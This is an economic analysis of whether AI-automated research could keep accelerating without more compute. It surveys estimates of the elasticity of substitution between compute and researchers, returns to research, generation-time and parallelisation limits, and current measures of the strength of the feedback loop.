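All these figures hold labour fixed, but a lab with capable AI systems can add labour too. If AI can do a researcher's whole job, the richer lab can use its compute to run 3.33 times as many AI researchers as well as 3.33 times as many experiments. Effort then rises 3.33-fold at any value of σ, or somewhat less while human staff still contribute much of the thinking. With an illustrative λ of 0.7, the full 3.33-fold rise would make progress 2.3 times as fast.

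If λ is at most 1, the purchase can immediately speed up research by no more than 3.33 times. Any larger speedup has to build up later, as better algorithms feed back into the research.

### What labs' purchases reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what labs bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. If labs had kept roughly the same amount of compute per employee as its price fell, that would suggest that neither input can replace the other. If they moved heavily into compute, the inputs are probably substitutes. For a lab that minimises its costs, the formula implies

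ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of this line is the elasticity of substitution.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted a separate constant for each company. The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and a growing workforce of AI researchers could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

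Whitfill and Wu then considered a problem with counting raw compute. As final models get larger, useful tests may have to get larger too. So they replaced experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

x × experimental compute / training compute.

The factor x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the final run is informative enough, x is 1,000. This change adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more near-frontier experiments.

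The same history supports both results because one version uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became cheaper relative to wages and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because each experiment became so much larger. Labs spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, so they probably can't easily replace them with more researchers.

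In the frontier-experiments version, the lab with $1 trillion may gain no research speed. If both labs use a tenth of their research compute for one final run and the rest for experiments, each can run 900 experiments at 1% of the size of its own final run. The richer lab's experiments are 3.33 times as large, but so is the final run they are meant to inform. To run more of them, it would have to train a smaller model than its compute allows.

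### How far to trust the two estimates

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would have little effect on the results, since the regression relies on changes. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, which is a poor basis for estimating how labs respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this version could be "badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the near-perfect fit (R² of 0.98).

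Their headcounts include sales and operations staff. Many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites, and they partly guessed which chips each company was using. They treat all workers as equally skilled and assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025. Labs may also have bought more compute per employee for reasons unrelated to price, such as researchers getting better at using it.

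The raw-compute estimate stays above 1 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone (which has the best wage data), 2.64 without 2024, and 1.49 for the years from 2020. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. With equal weights, it caps research effort at about 325 times its current level, so the difference might not matter in practice for a long time. The frontier-experiments estimate stays far below 1, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13.

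Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate drastically, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This favors the frontier-experiments version, but not decisively, because an added variable can make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues consider the study inconclusive, which seems fair.

### Does compute hold research back?

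Before anyone had estimates for AI labs, researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute would limit automated research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which only cognitive labour drives progress overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and better software doesn't greatly reduce the compute they need. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create most of its value by doing work across the whole economy.

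Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked to other industries. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, Epoch wrote, any acceleration from better software on fixed hardware would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Tom Davidson quotes this passage and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He can't work out where the tenfold limit comes from, but he reconstructs the argument from the ceiling the formula implies. He rounds ρ to −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about 6 times the current pace instead of 5. Economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

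He objects that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise labour by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, doubling labour with compute fixed raises effort to 1.38 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.7, and to 1.40 times at 0.9. No study of factories could reliably detect that difference, but the ceilings on effort at these two elasticities differ by a factor of a hundred.

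Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because, when one input becomes abundant, people eventually invent ways of working that make better use of it. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be too optimistic, because they would have to learn which new ways of working succeed, and some of that learning would require experiments.

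The manufacturing figures describe the effect of adding workers to a factory, so they are little help in estimating the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but Davidson is probably right that better researchers get more out of each experiment.

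The main dispute is over how much compute experiments need. Davidson points out that researchers can run smaller tests, design them better and stop them early. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. So a lab with a fixed number of chips can still run more experiments each year, provided the experiments don't have to grow with its largest model.

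Davidson replies that if experiments had to grow along with training runs, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than there was ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has continued. Progress has therefore not needed as many of these experiments as the world could once run, though that doesn't tell us how few a leading lab could manage with. OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, which left plenty for tests at 1% of their size.

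*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, provides more direct evidence for the sceptics. It reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable methods gain their advantage in big runs. Experiments may therefore be harder to shrink when their results matter more.

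Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This comes close to assuming the answer, since the two sides disagree about how much unlimited labour would help. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up.

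Davidson says the true value's position in that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, 1,000 times the labour already makes effort 10 times as high at one end of his range and 32 times as high at the other. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He isn't sure Epoch's authors would disagree with that estimate.

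### What past growth suggests

A historical argument also counts against a low σ. In 2012, a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the current AI boom. By a rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has since grown about 100 million-fold, while the number of frontier researchers has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

If σ is 0.7, the results are hard to believe whether compute and researchers were in balance in 2012 or are in balance now. If they were in balance in 2012, compute would now be so abundant that 1% more of it would raise research effort by only about 0.01%, yet labs spend most of their research money on it. If they are in balance now, compute was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have raised effort by only about 0.01%.

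Compute has become far cheaper relative to wages, which would lead labs to buy more of it per researcher even if the elasticity were 0.7. But at any elasticity below 1, compute's share of spending should have fallen as it got cheaper, and Whitfill and Wu's data show it rising.

A better defence is to count near-frontier experiments. Their number has changed much less than raw compute since 2012, so the history is compatible with researchers and near-frontier experiments being complements. Davidson accepts the historical argument against the simple formula but finds it weaker when applied to near-frontier experiments. So there is decent evidence against an elasticity of 0.7 when the input is raw compute, but very little evidence either way when it is near-frontier experiments.

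A thought experiment makes both versions of the sceptics' position look odd. If a lab had OpenAI's chips but its staff thought ten times more slowly, most people would expect it to make much slower progress. It would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking helped up to the speed of human researchers and then almost stopped helping. Sceptics can answer that the slow lab would leave chips idle, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more chips, which suggests that compute already constrains real labs.

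More compute might always speed up research, while extra labour multiplies the pace of research only up to some limit. If so, the lab with $1 trillion would keep an advantage that a rival with less compute could not overcome by running more AI researchers.

### Automated research on a fixed stock of chips

A ceiling on effort at one moment doesn't settle what happens over several years. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the lab buys no more chips. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed both to run an experiment and to run an AI researcher, the lab gets twice as many of each. With K for the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, effort becomes

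F(A × E, A × K) = A × F(E, K).

This holds for any σ. Even at 0.5, where unlimited labour can only double effort if the number of experiments is fixed, effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency because both inputs grow together. The pace of progress is then

dA/dt = θ × F(E, K)^λ × A^(φ+λ).

Only the last term varies. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on the exponent φ + λ, and complementary inputs alone don't prevent a speedup.

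It is optimistic to assume that experiments and AI researchers become cheaper at the same rate. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers mainly use inference, and a technique that makes one cheaper may not help the other. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1 and experiments become cheaper more slowly than AI researchers do, experiments eventually limit how fast research goes. This difference between the two may shrink as labs use more of their experimental compute to generate training data, which is also mostly inference.

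Near-frontier experiments are a harder case because, as Whitfill and Wu note, better algorithms improve them and the final run equally, so the ratio between the two doesn't change. A lab could avoid this by keeping its best model at the same level of capability for a while and using every efficiency gain to run more experiments, but that would be a difficult choice if rivals were about to release a better model.

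### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data, and that labs should now run experiments on research itself. A lab could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. Researchers could also take methods that worked in small training runs and test them in large ones. If most of the methods still worked, compute would be less of a bottleneck. Very few organisations could test methods at the largest scale, though, because doing so takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that experiments will settle the whole question.

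Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomise how much labour and compute each team gets. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI systems. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

The managers' answer about doubling both inputs would give an estimate of λ. If they expected 1.6 times the progress, λ would be about 0.68. To estimate σ, one would compare the speed-up from doubling both with the product of the speed-ups from doubling researchers alone and compute alone. If the product is smaller, the inputs are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes.

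A doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights and no parallelisation penalty, doubling one input multiplies progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.38 if it is 0.7 and 1.41 if it is 1, and no manager can guess that precisely. Questions about a tenfold change would be more useful, because the answers would range from 1.8 to 3.2 over the same values of σ.

A lab could cheaply test a tenfold change by cutting some teams to a tenth of their usual compute. If AI systems did the research, the lab could put 1,000 times as many researchers on a fixed compute budget. Research effort would then rise 4.5-fold if the elasticity of substitution were 0.7 and 32-fold if it were 1, a difference large enough to notice even in noisy data. But the AI systems would have to be good at every part of the job. If they lacked the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments, progress would stall,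 and the lab might wrongly blame a shortage of compute rather than a shortage of good researchers.

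## When would AI-aided research keep accelerating without more compute?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those tasks, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has studied the mathematics of such explosions, traces the idea to this passage.

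Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good requires, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues likewise object to Good that AI systems might do all of the research without accelerating it, because ideas can get harder to find faster than the systems improve. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

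### Ideas that get harder to find

Several recent models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In terms of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, it is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ.

This is Whitfill and Wu's equation with R for research effort and 1 − β in place of φ, so the higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort never grows, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress slows but never stops.

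For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, effort must grow just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage rise in efficiency that eventually follows a 1% rise in effort. When efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

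In most industries the return seems to be well below 1. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors reported in 2020 that American research effort had grown by about 5% a year since 1948, while total factor productivity (the economy's output from a given amount of labour and capital) had grown by only 1.4% a year. Their central estimate of the return is 0.32. If λ is 1, the country needs about 8.6 times as many researchers after each doubling of productivity to maintain the same growth rate.

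Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed these data in *Estimating Idea Production* and found them less informative than they look. Productivity and research effort rose almost in lockstep, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. They couldn't rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that researchers have no effect on productivity. The figure of 0.32 is therefore useful only to someone who already believes, as most people reasonably do from other evidence, that research drives productivity.

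### Feeding the gains back into research

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort can rise in proportion to A, as described earlier. Jones's equation then gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

AI-aided research keeps accelerating without more compute only if λ is larger than β. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the growth rate of efficiency A varies as A^0.1, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. With λ = 0.35, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.15), so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, even though AI is still improving AI.

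Cunningham and colleagues generalise this by tracing every route through which efficiency affects its own rate of improvement. In the direct route, higher efficiency makes the next idea harder or easier to find, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In another, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add research effort. The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it. Research keeps accelerating on its own if the strengths of all the routes add up to more than 1.

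In the example, the direct route contributes 0.5. The route through AI researchers contributes λ, because effort rises one for one with efficiency. The total is 1.1 when λ is 0.6 and 0.85 when λ is 0.35. If AI could do only part of the work, so that 1% more efficiency added only 0.5% more effort, the total would be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 even with the higher λ, and research would slow down.

The condition can also be written as

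return to research × response of research effort to efficiency > 1.

When λ is 0.6, the return is 1.2, and effort has to rise by at least 0.83% for each 1% of efficiency. Effort could also rise by more than 1%, because a lab can use better algorithms to make its AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. Ord regards models that count only the number of AI researchers as something of a lower bound for this reason. Knowing whether the return is above or below 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether research will accelerate.

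Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached almost the same threshold using stability theory instead of economics. He divides the research productivity gained from a small improvement by the productivity lost as ideas get harder to find. If this ratio, which he calls a reproduction number, is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. He counts only the share of AI's contribution that passes testing and ends up in the next model, so a lab whose AI systems propose thousands of ideas can still be below the threshold if its staff can check only a few of them.

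Burtsev also shows that a group of labs can cross the threshold even if no single lab does. For example, if two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and each gains another 0.4 from the other's, neither would accelerate alone, but the pair would have a reproduction number of 1.1. Labs hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and share software, so the loop inside a single lab may be the wrong thing to measure.

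### Why the formula reaches infinity

In the accelerating example, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the first ten together take 3.7 years, and each later set of ten takes half as long as the set before it. The infinite series adds up to 7.5 years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985. He supposed that AI took over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computer speed also doubled the researchers' speed. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so the whole series would take four years.

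Both dates follow from the mathematics and are not forecasts. When growth follows a power law with an exponent above 1, the doubling times always add up to a finite sum, so the formula reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would do this. Modellers expect the formula to fit for a while and then fail, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. The number of doublings before it fails is therefore more useful to estimate than the date.

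The early stages would also be hard to recognise. In the example, the second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of six, a difference too small for any existing measure of algorithmic progress to detect. Burtsev notes that a system just above the threshold may look like ordinary fast progress, while a lab below it can progress very fast because it has many people and chips. Ord adds that an elasticity measured over a few years can't settle whether growth will run away, because that depends on returns at levels of efficiency no one has reached yet. Such a measurement is still weak evidence.

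### The two purchases in this model

Suppose the lab that buys $1 trillion of compute a year and the lab that buys $300 billion have both fully automated their research, start with the same algorithms and keep their discoveries secret. The richer lab runs 3.33 times as many AI researchers and experiments, and the poorer lab's first doubling takes six months. According to the equation, the richer lab's extra compute multiplies its initial pace by 3.33^λ, which is 2.1 or 1.5 depending on λ, but doesn't change either exponent.

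| Time since both labs automated research | Richer lab's efficiency as a multiple of the poorer lab's, λ = 0.6 | The same, λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 135 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | formula has broken down | 5 |

If research keeps accelerating, the extra compute gives a lab a lead that keeps widening, which is roughly what Patel had in mind. If the acceleration fades, the lead still grows for a long time but levels off at about 17 times. That is five times the ratio of compute, so even a fading loop can bring increasing returns to scale in algorithmic efficiency if it is close enough to the threshold and has enough time. But over the two or three years in which a purchase has to pay for itself, the gain is less than proportional to the extra compute.

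The two columns differ only in λ, and nobody has measured λ accurately enough to choose between them.

### How large is the return to research in software?

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted each version's gain in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have produced the same gain. They measured research effort by how much testing the project completed each day, counted in test games. They estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, giving a return of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At those values, progress in a fully automated Stockfish project would slow slightly, with each doubling taking 6% longer than the last. But the data are also compatible with a return of 1.

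Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of its testing (23% a year) suggests a return of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. But this shortcut works only when growth has been steady, and much of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

For each of four other fields, the team had only one overall rate of progress. They combined it with a very vague prior guess (90% range: 0.03 to 37) and measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. The range for chess below comes from its standard error.

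| Field | Rate of progress | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | doubling every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | doubling every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | doubling every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
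| Linear programming | doubling every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above it. The SAT solver estimate is weaker than it looks, because its two-year doubling time was inferred by combining a study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance. Measuring research effort by counting authors also leaves out computing power. If researchers in a field had far more chips in 2022 than in 2012, effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true return is lower than estimated.

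Forethought relies mainly on data from language models, because they are the systems most likely to automate research. The compute needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. The cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because chips got cheaper and sellers cut their margins. Forethought uses a halving time between these two figures, six months, for both training and running, and compares that rate of improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so a fully automated research loop would accelerate.

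Estimates of this return range from about 0.5 to 2.1, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, counting both staff and experimental compute, has roughly tripled each year. With that growth in effort, Forethought's six-month doubling time implies a return of about 1.3. The eight-month doubling time implies 0.95, and the ends of its range imply 0.5 and 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1 in their calibration, based on efficiency also tripling each year, but they cite another estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic improvements together, which would imply a return of 2.1.

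Forethought argues that efficiency measures miss a lot of progress. Techniques applied after the main training run, such as giving a model tools or teaching it to reason step by step, often help as much as five times more training compute would. Some improvements also let models do things that no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Counting both kinds of progress would raise the estimated return.

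The slower gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale imply a lower return. At 1.5 times a year, with effort tripling each year, the return would be only about 0.4. That estimate may be too low if researchers would look for different methods once compute stopped growing.

A return somewhere around 1 seems the fairest reading, with room on both sides. Unfortunately that is also where the answer matters most.

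### How fast and how far?

Automating AI research could matter a great deal even if the feedback loop fades. Forethought expects that soon after AI systems can do all AI research, a lab could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers today. That would cause a one-time jump in the pace of progress before any feedback begins.

Suppose this jump shortens the doubling time of efficiency from six months to one month. In the fading example, with λ at 0.35, each later doubling takes 11% longer, so the doubling time is back to six months after 17 doublings. By then efficiency has risen about 150,000-fold in nearly four years, a gain that would have taken more than eight years at the old pace. In the accelerating example, with λ at 0.6, the first thousandfold gain takes seven and a half months. Forethought itself claims that the first fully automated systems could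 produce dramatically more advanced ones "within months" on fixed computing power.

The initial jump to a sixfold speedup is itself doubtful. If λ is 0.35, it requires about 170 times the research effort, counting experiments as well as researchers, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't increase its experiments that much on the first day. If λ is 0.6, the jump requires about 20 times the effort. A low λ therefore makes a large jump unlikely as well as making the loop fade.

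The model also puts no upper limit on efficiency, although there must be one. If algorithms can become only ten times more efficient, the burst of progress should be short, but if they can become a million times more efficient, even the fading case is worth taking seriously.

### The time around the loop

AI researchers improve in steps, because a lab has to test an idea, train a new model with it and deploy that model before it gets better researchers. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every better algorithm took effect as soon as an AI researcher found it. Ord calls the time one cycle of testing, training and deployment takes the generation time, and shows that it changes which outcomes are mathematically possible.

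If each generation of AI takes three months to produce the next, a lab can get only four generations a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a larger gain than the last, but a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. For the curve to reach infinity by a fixed date, the lab would need infinitely many generations before then, so the time each one takes would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve would not reach infinity by any date.

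Whether research keeps accelerating depends little on the gain from each trip around the feedback loop. A constant gain is enough if the trips get shorter fast enough.

Rounds of AI-aided improvement seem unlikely to keep getting shorter indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a fixed model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought replies that labs can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs, since a method that needs half the compute can train the same model in half the time. Ord accepts that this could make rounds considerably shorter, but expects their length to reach a minimum.

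In a course he thinks likely, progress starts out exponential at human speed, then grows faster than exponentially while automation shortens the loop. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off near some upper limit.

Progress could still be fast and dangerous without continuing to accelerate. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. His argument rules out infinitely fast progress, which few people expected, but it is a much stronger objection to claims about how quickly a lead can grow.

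The earlier table assumes that both labs use each improvement immediately. If they can instead replace their AI researchers only every six months, when a new model is ready, the richer lab's lead after two years is much smaller in the accelerating case, at about 10 times instead of 135. In the fading case, it falls only from 2.7 times to 2.3. The delay matters more in the accelerating case because the richer lab has more to gain from compounding.

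Burtsev gives a formula for the limit. However much effort a lab adds, a small lead can't grow faster than

ln(reproduction number) / generation time.

In the accelerating example, the reproduction number is 1.2. With a generation time of six months, a small lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. If the generation time were one month, the lead could double in under four months. Past a certain point, a lab would therefore gain more from training its models sooner than from buying more chips, unless the chips let it train them sooner.

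### How many researchers can work at once?

Taken literally, Jones's equation implies that adding enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right, because today's tools limit how much of the work can happen at once, though better tools could raise that limit. Ho and Whitfill also pointed out this flaw in the equation.

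He proposes that the useful amount of research effort is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw supply of researchers and equipment. The other is what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem and combine their results. Examples include a system that coordinates teams of AI agents and a simulator good enough for engineers to test many changes to a production line at once.

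This adds a third race to the model, between the number of AI researchers and the number who can usefully work together. In a simplified version using the earlier numbers, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the supply of AI researchers rises one for one with efficiency. If the number who can usefully work together rises just as fast, Trammell's limit has no effect. If it rises by only 0.9% for each 1% of efficiency, research still accelerates, but each doubling is about 3% quicker than the last instead of 7%. At 0.83%, growth stays exponential, and below that it slows over time.

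According to Trammell, if efficiency has historically grown more slowly than research effort, his limit only makes an explosion less likely. If efficiency has grown faster, as Forethought believes, that is no longer enough to settle whether an explosion would occur. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so historical data contain little information about the other constraint.

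He also argues that AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without training, and they don't leave to found a rival company. He expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but thinks there would still be a limit. Their similarity is also a weakness, because a hundred copies of one brilliant researcher share the same blind spots. He suggests that labs might deliberately train AI researchers to differ.

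Trammell doesn't estimate the limit and says researchers have barely studied it. A lab could easily start by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and seeing at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. It could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changes, though the result would apply to only one small problem.

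### Spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with the parts of model building where results take little compute to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture, which takes expensive training runs to test. Because the help would be uneven, progress could come in spurts.

If a process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI cuts only the second step's compute by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by just under half. Overall efficiency doesn't quite double, however long the AI keeps working on the second step. The loop might look self-sustaining at first, while improvements to the second step still save a lot of compute, and then stall because the first step accounts for nearly all the compute still used.

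Some steps also have a natural ceiling. If a piece of chip-level code already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. Forethought describes a survey of algorithms of all kinds over several decades, in which close to half of the algorithm families had essentially no gain in efficiency on large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

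AI systems might also learn to improve whichever step has become the bottleneck. Burtsev's model allows for this, since a new architecture or scientific advance can open up new ideas after the old ones run out. Even an acceleration that ended after a hundredfold gain would probably be very valuable to a lab that got it a year before its rivals.

### Better algorithms without broadly better AI

The loop requires AI systems to be good at AI research, but not necessarily at law, nursing or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones don't.

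Growth in broad capabilities depends on how much of each efficiency gain reaches them and whether that share shrinks. In the accelerating example, the routes add up to 1.1. Suppose the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency falls by 0.2% for every 1% rise in efficiency. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 leaves 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows while algorithmic progress keeps accelerating.

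Ord argues that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's kinds of AI system good at work that nobody knows how to grade. This is plausible because reinforcement learning is biased towards work that a computer can mark. He also argues that a model that was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test could in principle have an infinite time horizon, but might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas.

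Narrow progress could still lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trained only to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them with almost everything. Until then, a lab risks spending heavily on a loop that works as hoped but produces excellent research software that most customers have no use for.

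Data could cause the same problem. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that models improved largely because labs trained them on better text and better problems. If he is right, AI researchers would have to produce good data as well as clever methods. It seems that a lab can gain only once from filtering poor text out of a training set. Building new tasks for reinforcement learning seems more open-ended, and AI systems could design many of them if they can also check the answers. An earlier study of language models concluded that most better methods let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. Each view might hold for different subjects. An AI system can generate and check a million programming exercises overnight, but it may have to wait a year to find out whether its advice to a struggling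 business was good.

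## Is the feedback loop that strong today?

AI systems already help with research at the labs, so people can try to measure how strong the loop is. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put current numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They concluded, very tentatively, that the loop isn't yet strong enough to keep research accelerating on its own but is getting stronger.

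### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that better algorithms raise it just as extra training compute does, with the same slope of 6.5. The condition then becomes

return to research × 6.5 × gain in research effort per index point > 1.

With efficiency and research effort both tripling each year, the return is 1, so the last factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

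If researchers double algorithmic efficiency, the index rises by 4.5 points. With a return of 1, the next doubling takes no longer than the last only if research effort has doubled too, so those 4.5 points of capability have to double it. The threshold is therefore a rise in research effort of about 17% per index point (0.154 in natural logs).

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They treat research uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises researchers' output, as negligible at that time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

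ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives the loop a strength of 0.56, below the threshold of 1. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and no added chips or staff, a loop of that strength would make each doubling of efficiency take 16% longer than the last, compared with 41% without any help from AI. The loop would also widen the gap between the two labs in Amodei's question. If the lab with $1 trillion has a model 7.8 points ahead, and each point makes research 9% more productive, its model would make research about twice as productive as its rival's model would.

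In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How easily the answer changes

The table varies two of the inputs. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a result from the paper.

| True uplift over the 16 points | Gain per index point | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
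|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 times | 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.35 |

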